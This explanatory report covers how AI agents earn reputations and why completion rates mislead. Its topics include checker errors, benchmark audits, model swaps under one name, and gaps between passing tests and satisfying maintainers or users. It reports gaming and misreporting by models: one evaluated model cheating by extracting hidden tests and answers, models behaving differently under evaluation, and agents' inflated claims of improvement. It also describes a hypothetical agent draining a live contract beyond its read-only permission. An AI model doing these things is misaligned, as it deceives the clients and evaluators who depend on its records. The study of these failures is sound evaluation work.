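# User and peer feedback as reputation signals for AI agents, and the limits of completion rates

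## What a reputation for an AI agent is, and who supplies it

An AI agent is a language model with software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so that it can act for someone over many steps. It may repair a program, book a trip or settle a customer's refund. People usually cannot judge the quality of an agent's work before handing over a job, so they look at how it did on earlier ones. Its reputation is a record of that earlier work that others can consult, and it is useful only to the extent that past work predicts future work.

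An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. The term comes from economics, where the principal-agent problem is the risk that whoever takes on a task has their own motives and lets the principal down. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents, says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though it notes experiments in which models tailored their behaviour to an evaluation. The more common problem is an imperfect objective, which an agent can satisfy in a way that defeats its purpose. A *peer agent* is another AI agent that works with, buys from or delegates to the agent whose reputation is being assessed.

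Evidence about an agent's reputation comes from checkers, users and other agents. A *checker* is the procedure that decides whether a task counts as done, such as a test suite, a database check or a written rubric. The *completion rate* is the share of attempted tasks that a checker counts as done, so 460 passes in 500 attempts is 92%. A *user rating* is a score, or a thumb up or down, from the person who used the agent, and a *peer rating* is a score from another agent after an interaction. A *feedback record* is a stored rating that includes who gave it, whom it rates, the task and the supporting evidence. A *reputation score* is a number computed from many feedback records to predict how the agent will behave.

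A score alone leaves out how much evidence lies behind it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, an economic model of markets for AI agents, therefore describe a reputation by two numbers between 0 and 1: F, how favourable the evaluations are, and M, how deep the record behind them is. The volume of work that clients entrust to the agent, v(F, M), rises with both. It is zero when either is zero, on the assumption that a perfect score with no history attracts as little business as a long history of failure. (Real clients do sometimes try a newcomer, which the model leaves aside.)

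Having no reputation also differs from having a bad one. *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* (Yu and Singh, 2002) splits an agent's belief about another agent into three parts that add up to 1: trustworthy, untrustworthy and undecided. The belief about a complete newcomer is entirely undecided. If a system shows only one number and starts newcomers in the middle of the scale, they look the same as agents with long, evenly mixed records.

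A good reputation also does not settle whether to hire an agent. Tomašev and colleagues use "reputation" for an agent's public history and "trust" for the private threshold a client sets for a particular job, so an agent with an excellent history can still fall short of what a hospital requires.

### One job, from selection to rating

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) illustrates most of the cycle with an invented case. A task owner needs a security audit of a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) that controls $10 million. The owner describes the job and specifies that experts will check the result by reviewing it by hand and trying to break it.

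Suppose an owner is choosing between two agents. The first has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, as measured by automated tests, and 10 security audits that only automated scanners checked. The second has done 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and human experts checked those audits. Pooling all the tasks puts the first agent ahead, at about 92% against 87%. Chishti and colleagues keep a separate history for each type of work and give more weight to stricter checks, which leads the owner to pick the second agent.

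While the agent works, the owner can wait for the result or watch the process. Tomašev and colleagues describe watching as tracking intermediate states, the resources the agent consumes and the methods it uses. Watching takes more resources than waiting, but people can only rate conduct that someone observed, so the owner's choice limits what the record can later contain.

The agent then reports four critical vulnerabilities, and the reviewers confirm them. The system stores an evidence event with seven fields: the agent, the task, the kind of check, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and an "integrity" field for later disputes, reversals or penalties. The strength field only ranks the checks, with static analysis (inspecting code without running it) lowest, then automated tests, then adversarial review by experts.

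The owner then rates the audit as a piece of work she had to use. If the auditing agent bought a code search from a peer agent during the audit, the two agents may also rate each other. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the outcome, which is what happened, from the rating, which is testimony about what happened. The two can differ because a careless or dishonest rater may give a good job a bad rating.

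Somebody combines the records into a score, in the simplest case by averaging them, and the score informs the next selection. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, the score first filters the candidates and then determines how much freedom the chosen agent gets. Agents with a low reputation face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation run with minimal intervention. A sudden fall in the score should cancel an agent's permissions at once.

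An agent gathers new records only when clients choose it. If an undeserved low score leads clients to pass it over, the score can last because no new evidence contradicts it.

### Completion, service and authority

The owner of the smart contract may want to know whether the audit was done, whether it was useful to her, and whether the agent stayed within what she had authorised. An audit can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Even if the four vulnerabilities are real and the reviewers pass the work, the report may have left the worst flaw until page forty, or arrived after the contract went live. The agent may also have proved one flaw by moving money out of the live contract, when it had permission only to read the code.

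The checker supplies the evidence on completion. Evidence on service must come from the user, who can report only what she noticed. Evidence on whether the agent stayed within its authority is harder to get, because someone must compare a log of its actions with its permissions, and neither a test suite nor a satisfied user does that by default. Yu and Singh identified this gap in 2002, noting that passwords and certificates establish that a party holds an authorisation but not that the party will use it as expected.

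The ledger that Tomašev and colleagues sketch would record whether the agent succeeded, how much time and computing it used, whether it met deadlines and constraints, and how the client judged the output. They also point out that an agent may act within its authority, carrying out a malicious instruction exactly as its principal gave it. The agent's reputation may then suffer for harm that is the principal's responsibility.

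Merging the three kinds of evidence creates a practical problem because reputation helps decide permissions. An operator who gives an agent access to payments because of its completion rate is using evidence about finishing tasks to judge the agent's restraint.

### From market ratings to agent registries

Online markets faced this problem first. Around 2000, strangers trading over the internet had little information about each other except past ratings, and economists soon studied how well those ratings worked. The research that Gatta and colleagues review found that reciprocity and timing shape the feedback people leave, and that reputation has less effect on sellers' behavior when they can easily change names. Yu and Singh's model dates from the same period. Its agents acted for people and businesses and asked their acquaintances about strangers, but the model was run only in simulations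 of 100 to 500 agents.

Web services, which are programs that other programs call over a network, had registries too. According to Chard and colleagues, those registries recorded providers' claims about their services, not how the services behaved. Researchers built reputation systems to supply the missing information, but the early ones remained prototypes because they lacked raters. This is not very surprising, since a programmer whose software calls a currency converter has little reason to review it.

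Agents might supply the missing raters, since an agent can write a rating and its reasons after every call with little effort. The review services of 2025 and 2026, including agent.reviews and Cairn, build on this idea. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public blockchain registries for agents' identities, feedback and independent checks. According to *AgentValve* (2026), the contracts went live on Ethereum in January 2026. A companion proposal from February 2026 holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work, which gives the evaluator control of the money.

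Agent registrations and feedback grew quickly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 feedback records on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one address for reaching a service.

### What carries the reputation

Even a name with a working agent behind it is hard to rate. Ratings attach to the name, but the agent's behaviour depends on its model, prompt, memory and tools, and the operator can change any of these at any time.

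In the spring of 2026, three product changes led to complaints about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze during long spells of thinking (InfoQ, 2026, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes*). On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive, according to Anthropic's report (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to be less verbose to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, and this hurt the quality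 of the code.

The model's weights and name stayed the same throughout. Users complained for six weeks, and Anthropic admits that it had trouble at first telling their complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems.

A long record makes such a change harder to see. If an update cuts the true success rate of the agent with 460 successes in 500 tasks to 60%, it will have about 490 successes in 550 after fifty more tasks, and its completion rate will still be about 89%.

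*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an agent's behaviour shifts when an operator replaces its model. The researchers wrote one persona and one set of memories for a rule-abiding office assistant and loaded them onto three open-weight models (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). Each agent first stated how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose among several actions in a workplace scenario and received a message challenging its choice. The experiment used 96 such items from 12 regulated fields in 5,760 trials, some without the persona and memories. A separate language model judged the answers.

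With the shared persona and memories, Gemma followed the rules after pressure in 97.1% of trials, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Switching between Gemma and GLM changed compliance by 3.3 percentage points, and replacing Gemma with DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM could be due to chance, and restarting the same model had no measurable effect.

These effects are small and come from multiple-choice questions, and the interval around the 2.5-point figure almost reaches zero. But a cautious principal cares about the violation rate, which was 2.9% with Gemma and 6.2% with GLM, so a change of model under the same name could double it. Asking the agent would not have helped, because every model professed strong commitment to the rules in every trial.

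One response is to attach the reputation to the agent's exact configuration. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) calls for letting other organisations check which model and prompt are running, because behaviour depends on both. But every update then produces a new agent with an empty record, so a product that changes weekly would never build one. *Governable Individuals* (2026) notes that certifying an agent afresh after each change gives up any lasting identity, but also that a registered name outlasts the thing it named. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) would instead define the agent by its continuing identity, memory and code, and treat a new model as a migration, provided that somebody with authority approves it. This rule is workable for deciding which agent inherits a record, but Kang and colleagues' results suggest that it predicts behaviour poorly, since the persona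 and memories they used raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and made no measurable difference to the other two models.

The reputation could also rest on the agent's owner, who at least has something to lose, but open registries do not guarantee that a record stays with the owner who earned it. In Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The owner can also rewrite the file that describes the agent, while feedback stays attached to the agent's ID number. A buyer can therefore acquire an agent's name and good record and use them for a different agent.

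An owner can also burn a name for profit. In Gatta and colleagues' model an honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business, and a dishonest one can seize a larger share θ and start again under a new name at a fixed cost κ. With no deposit to forfeit, the immediate gain from cheating is at least

(θ − f) · v(F, M) − κ

and it grows with reputation, because reputation brings in the business. To put invented numbers on it: an agent that handles $100,000 a month, earns 2% and could take half gains $48,000 by absconding, before the cost of the new name. That equals 24 months of honest fees. Leaving aside interest and running costs, cheating pays if a fresh name can win back the old volume sooner than that.

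None of these carriers is sufficient alone, but a record could hold more than one of them: the name, the accountable owner, and the version that did the work. The version is the easiest to leave out, and Chishti and colleagues' seven fields include no entry for the model or prompt version. The time of a rating could substitute for the version if every user received updates at once. But Anthropic's changes reached different groups of users on different schedules, so two people who rated Claude Code on the same April afternoon may have been rating different versions.

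## What a completion rate measures and what it leaves out

If a record identifies the version that did each job, the simplest figure to compute from it is the completion rate, the share of attempts that passed a checker. The figure is easy to produce because nobody has to ask users for their opinions. But somebody must first decide what the task is, what counts as doing it and which attempts to include. Any of these decisions can change the completion rate by more than the difference between two competing agents' rates.

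### The task and the attempts

Clients set the tasks in a marketplace, whereas a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that its builders chose for comparing systems. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, draws its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task is an issue, such as a bug report, that programmers have already resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must change the code without seeing the tests used to check its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The others already pass and should still pass afterward, as a check that the agent has not broken anything else.

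A completion rate depends heavily on the size of the unit it counts. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that places agents in a simulated software company. Each of its 101 assignments has 26 simulated colleagues who hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Requiring several tests to pass together can produce a gap like this. An agent with a 63% chance of passing each of six independent tests has about a 6% chance of passing all six.

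A completion rate depends on whether retries count. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, asked six experienced programmers to do 84 tasks in terminal programs, which people operate by keyboard in a text window. The programmers succeeded on 76.4% of first attempts, then retried the tasks they had failed until they had passed them all, so a rate based on final outcomes would have been 100%.

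Some failures also have little to do with the agent. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) covers a Northwestern University study of agents that repaired 112 real security bugs. A hidden background check in the agent software made commands stall, which looked like a failing of the model. In another case, the agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark scored it as a failure because a test the agent had added clashed with the benchmark's test file. An operator could count such runs as failures, repeat them or drop them. Telling the agents how to build and test the code also raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 points.

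### Self-reports, tests, final states and rubrics

The easiest way to measure completion is to count a task as done when the agent says it is. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied code changes that agents offered as performance improvements. It re-ran changes that projects had rejected and found that most of the claimed improvements failed. Rejected changes are probably worse than average, so this does not give the error rate for all such claims, but it is a good reason not to base a completion rate on agents' own claims.

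Self-reports can still contain information that other checkers miss. One agent in the Northwestern study used web search almost at once to download the official fix. Its report afterwards described its patch as similar to that fix and named the source, whereas a test suite would have recorded only that the patch passed.

Tests are quick and anyone can run them again, but they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Help Net Security describes a bug that crashes the programming language PHP. One patch repairs the faulty logic. Another simply rejects any odd-looking input with an error, so PHP no longer crashes but also refuses some legitimate calls. Both pass PHP's existing tests, and the only test that tells them apart is the one written for the fix by PHP's maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter the project. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the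 crash for about 90% of bugs but passed the maintainers' tests for about 61%, so its completion rate depends on which check is used.

For tasks that do not produce code, a checker can inspect the final state of the system. Hu and colleagues wrote checks that run a command and compare its output, search for a file with certain contents, or look for text on the final screen. An attempt passes only if every check succeeds. To guard against accidental passes, they planted a task-specific marker in 30 of the 84 tasks and looked for it at the end.

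A final-state check gives the same result whether the agent took a direct route or a long one full of mistakes. It also covers only the parts of the state that its author listed. If an agent books the right flight and then a second one by mistake, a check that looks only for the first booking will still pass the run.

Readability and adherence to a project's conventions are harder to test automatically, but a person or a *judge model* (a language model that scores another system's work) can assess them against a written rubric. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) combine tests with such a rubric in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Their company, Cognition, which sells a coding agent, had more than 20 maintainers write tasks based on their own projects and list the faults that would make them refuse a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of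 the rubric that it meets. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. These figures are averages over five runs at the level of reasoning effort that worked best for the model, so a client who uses the default setting may get worse results.

One FrontierCode task asks for a function that prints warnings. Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines straight to the error output. The printed text is correct, so the code would pass an ordinary test. It fails the rubric because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. A maintainer who will look after the code for years has reason to call this unfinished, but a client who needs a script for one afternoon probably does not.

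### How checker errors distort the rate

Judge models make many mistakes in both directions. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 agent-written patches, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. Stronger tests showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low reasoning effort and 45% at high effort, and no model at any setting accepted fewer. The label is disputable for 32 of the 55, because the original issue may not have required what the failing test checked.

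*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, as a reviewer, accepted 77.0% of wrong work and rejected 7.8% of correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4% of wrong work but rejected 58.4% of correct work.

The effect on a completion rate follows from these two numbers. Let r be the share of tasks the agent really did correctly, a the share of wrong work that the checker accepts, and b the share of correct work that it rejects. The measured rate is then

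r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a = a + r(1 − a − b)

The factor (1 − a − b), known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong work equally often. The measured gap between two agents is their true gap multiplied by J. With Opus 5.5 as the checker, J is about 0.15. An agent that is right 90% of the time would measure about 91%, and one that is right 60% of the time would measure about 86%, so a true gap of 30 points would shrink to less than 5. With GPT-6 Astra as the checker, both agents would measure about 41%. These figures assume that the checkers' error rates carry over to the new tasks, but the error rates may well be lower on easier work.

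Ordinary tests can be wrong too, even after careful vetting. To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and it kept 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of those 500, which its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

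In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In one, the task was to write a tool that reads type information from Python code, and the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned. A correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy described a single fault in a function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

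The auditors chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If those were close to impossible from the description alone, an agent relying only on skill would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

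OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers judged that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least about ten of those percentage points must come from broken ones.

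Better tests are possible, but they take more work. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, compares SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, whose makers wrote 113 tasks from scratch and the checks by hand. An independent judge disputed the verdict in 32.4% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.4% on DeepSWE.

### What maintainers would accept

Passing sound tests doesn't guarantee that anyone would use the work. In August 2025, *Research Update* from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards on a small scale. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of runs. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could merge into its code without further work.

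Four of the 15 passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, and one got the core function wrong. The researchers estimated that each of the four would take an average of 26 minutes to repair. The original programmers needed an average of 1.3 hours for a whole task, so the agent did much of the work but didn't finish it.

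In a larger study from March 2026, METR had four actual maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, review 296 AI-written code changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 had written the changes, which covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. In the main analysis, the maintainers saw only changes that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

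Reviewers are inconsistent, so the study also measured how often they would accept good human work. Maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. On the adjusted scale, acceptance averaged about 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after allowing for noise, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

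Maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's standards, for breaking other code, and for failing to solve the problem at all. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the report as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to basic functional errors. The mix of reasons also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing changes to be functionally wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

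The maintainers rejected a third of the human-written changes that had been merged, so they may have been too strict. The researchers therefore also counted any change that the maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to mergeable, but the adjusted scores were still roughly half the test scores. The gap varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so some of the variation may reflect how strict each reviewer was.

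The main caveat is that each agent submitted once and could not revise, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, but they were told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

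The study also assumed that maintainers would have rejected anything that failed the tests. In a side check of 27 problems, the researchers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. The OpenAI audit suggests that such errors are more common on hard problems. If so, the true gap is somewhat narrower than 24 points.

The newest of the five models in the study dates from September 2025, and much stronger ones have followed. Later results use other methods, so they cannot update the 24-point figure, but they suggest that the problem persists in newer models. In the Northwestern study, a third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped a crash failed the maintainers' tests. Opus 4.8's low scores on FrontierCode and the SWE-CoWork results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra fit the same pattern.

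Merges in real projects may be no better a measure than staged reviews, because the person who ran the agent often merges its work. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects had merged 57% of 1,105 closed performance fixes by agents, with rates ranging from 30% for Devin to 73% for Codex, Claude Code and Jules. The person who ran the agent also did the merging in 81% of merged cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. Such merges usually take minutes and leave no review. Devin's low rate is also partly due to timing, because it produced nearly all the fixes from early 2025, when projects accepted almost none.

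Merged work may still need repair. *Who Finishes the Job* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones, and in 69.6% of cases the same agent made the fix. A record that counts merges would count the faulty change and its repair as two completed tasks for that agent.

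### How to count cheating

An agent can also pass a check by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to improve the result. METR found this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

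The evaluation estimated a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Like a completion rate, a time horizon is calculated from passes and failures. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust.

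For a client who wants to know how often an agent does a job within the rules, a cheated pass is a failure. Discarding cheated runs can inflate the completion rate, because an agent that cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve would have those tasks removed from its denominator. Practice varies. The 2025 study of 18 tasks dropped runs in which the agent had found the human solution online, while Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that gives such runs a zero.

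The boundary is not always clear. One agent in the Northwestern study searched a project's history, found an earlier related fix and reproduced it almost line for line. The researchers acknowledge that a human programmer would have searched there too, and they blame the benchmark for leaving the answer available.

### Comparing two agents

Even with a perfect checker and no cheating, small differences between completion rates mean little. Suppose one agent has done 94 of 100 tasks and another 90 of 100. Each result is a sample from the work the agent might do, and a Wilson interval gives a range of underlying success rates that would fit it. For a measured share p in n attempts, the interval is

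(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The first agent's interval runs from 87.5% to 97.2% and the second's from 82.6% to 94.5%, so they overlap across most of their length. Overlap alone does not prove that two agents are equal, but a direct comparison is no more decisive. It puts the first agent's advantage anywhere from about −3.5 to +11.5 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between 94% and 90%, a client would need roughly 700 tasks from each agent, or fewer if both did the same tasks.

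More data would not cure a difference in the kind of work. In this invented example, agent A mostly gets easy tasks and agent B mostly gets hard ones:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 86 of 100 (86%) |
| Agent B | 20 of 20 (100%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

B does better on both kinds of task, but its overall completion rate is 18 points lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. At their current success rates, B would complete 92% of A's mix of work, and A would complete 59% of B's. This happens easily, because a sensible operator sends the hardest jobs to the best agent, which lowers that agent's completion rate.

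Separating the tasks by difficulty removes the reversal but leaves fewer tasks in each group. A completed 10 of 20 hard tasks, so its true completion rate could plausibly be between 30% and 70%, which includes B's 60%. The table is therefore strong evidence that the totals mislead, but only weak evidence that B is better.

Similar completion rates can also come from success on different tasks. Hu and colleagues compared their six programmers with an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which saw the same screens as text and had three fresh attempts at each of the 84 tasks. The people passed 385 of 504 first attempts (76.4%), and the agent passed 209 of 252 runs (82.9%). Yet the rank correlation between the people's and the agent's success rates on individual tasks was only 0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.57. (A value of 1 would mean that ordering the tasks by success rate gave the same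 order for both, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated.) The agent did well and the people badly on five tasks, and the reverse was true on six.

The correlation between human and agent success rates may be weak partly because three runs per task allow only four possible rates. Keystroke counts are a finer measure, and their correlation was 0.77. Tasks that took people more typing generally took the agent more too, even though people and the agent often failed at different tasks.

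## Why an agent that finishes the task can be rated poorly

A checker compares an agent's work with a specification written in advance, but the user compares it with what she wanted, some of which she may never have said. She also has to read the answer, act on it and live with any side effects. An agent can meet the specification and still fail her on any of these points, much as METR's maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests.

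### The same task from different people

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate a web browser for the user. It kept the 74 tasks fixed and varied who asked for them. In 38 tasks, the agent had to gather and compare information on live websites. The other 36 required an action, such as sending an email or booking a stay, on replicas of well-known sites.

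A language model (GPT-5.6-terra) wrote the requests while playing 44 invented users, or personas. Each of 11 domains had an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a "practical" user working to a deadline. The model received a persona's profile and the original instruction, then wrote the request as that person might, leaving things out or adding conditions. The agent saw neither the profile nor the original instruction, but it could ask up to five questions. Nine models each did every task five times, once for each of four personas and once from the original wording, for a total of 3,330 runs.

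Each run received two scores. Task completion was the share of the original instruction's requirements that the agent met, except on action tasks, which were scored all or nothing. Satisfaction was a rating from 1 to 5 that the persona gave after seeing the agent's final answer and the browser tabs it had left open.

Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 when a persona made the request. Each of the nine models lost between 28% and 45% of its score. The last column of the table covers only runs in which the agent met every requirement.

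| Who asked | Average task completion | Runs that met every requirement | Share of those runs rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.689 | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| Experts | 0.504 | 27.4% | 57.1% |
| Practical users | 0.445 | 24.4% | 54.9% |
| Young adults | 0.414 | 22.9% | 76.3% |
| Older adults | 0.402 | 22.5% | 64.0% |

Across the personas, 646 runs met every requirement. Only 62.7% of them received the top rating, and 25.9% received a 3 or lower, compared with 9.5% of fully completed runs for the original instructions.

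These ratings came from a simulated user, GPT-5.6-terra, which also wrote the requests. A separate instance of the model graded the information tasks. When two people rated 990 of the runs on the same scale, each matched the simulated user's score exactly about 37% of the time and came within one point nearly 80% of the time. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 146 people with simulated users on tasks such as planning a trip or choosing a gift. The two groups differed in the feedback they gave and in how aware they were of the assistant's false statements, but they largely agreed on how useful the conversations were.

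Some of the gap between 62.7% and 84.1% may also arise because the model rated the original requests without a profile, so no tight budget or short attention span could lower its ratings. The results are good evidence that a finished task can leave a user dissatisfied, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

### Requirements the user never stated

One of the practical users asked for a simple dinner from a store's buy-one-get-one-free offers. The agent, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. This met three of the four rubric items, but the user rated it 2 out of 5 and mentioned the list of options when explaining why. The user had probably wanted one meal and thought it too obvious to say. The agent had not quite finished the task, but the rating was much lower than a score of 75% would suggest.

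Li and colleagues measured how much such omissions matter by examining the 1,230 persona runs that scored below the original instruction on the same task and model. In 17.1% of these runs, the agent lost points only on requirements that the user had never raised. The share was 22.9% for older adults and 6.2% for experts, who tend to know what they need to specify. Most of the other runs (59.9% of the 1,230) lost points through ordinary mistakes, in which the agent took up what the user had said but got at least one part of it wrong.

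When a user leaves out part of the instruction, the checker can also wrongly fail an agent that did what the user asked. The instruction for one health task named three businesses, but the older adult who passed it on asked only for a gym nearby. The agent (Kimi K3) found a different gym. The user was satisfied, but the agent scored zero on the rubric.

Agents could ask users for missing details, but only 24% of the 609 questions they asked concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on persona requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be due to chance, and it took 9.5 more steps per task.

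This result is weak evidence about how well questions work with real people, because the simulated users often made up their answers. In a typical failure, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas answered 2025 or 2026, but the replica site only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. With the original wording, the agent asked nothing and passed.

### Correct answers that do not help

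Even when users do say how they want to be helped, they often don't get that kind of help. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models as chat assistants, again with simulated users, on 806 tasks in six fields, including programming, mathematics tutoring and customer service. A judge model scored whether the assistant had met each user's needs, counting only needs that the user had expressed and the assistant had been able to respond to. The judge's scores show where a user would have grounds for complaint, but not what rating she would give.

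The programming tasks had executable tests, so correctness can be measured separately from helpfulness. The program passed its tests in 4,594 scored conversations, but in 43.8% of these the assistant left at least one expressed need partly or wholly unmet. The share was 22.3% for a professional who wanted detailed, typed code, 64.9% for a learner who wanted examples first, and 66.7% for a user who wanted plain language. A record made up only of test results is therefore a poor guide for a client who cannot read code well.

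In one of these conversations, a user asked the Claude model Fable 5.1 to walk through its program. The program and the numerical answer in the worked example were both correct. But the program subtracted a term from a count, and the model wrongly explained what that term removed, leaving the user with a false idea of why the code works.

A different problem with the mathematics tutors was that they gave too much away. Some simulated students wanted a hint first so they could do the reasoning themselves, while others wanted a demonstration. All 20 models served the second group better, with an average score of 86.6 out of 100, compared with 75.3 for the students who wanted hints. The gap was the same size on problems where every student reached a correct conclusion. In one case, GPT-6 Luna set up a whole problem for a student who had asked for a hint, leaving her only the final sum to evaluate.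 A checker that looks at the answer would count this as a success, but the student didn't get the practice she wanted.

Adapting an answer to its reader can also make it less complete. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the users' profiles, it wrote shorter answers to information requests from older adults. These answers met fewer of the requirements, and satisfaction did not improve. Experts got longer answers and rated them 0.34 points higher, although completion did not measurably change.

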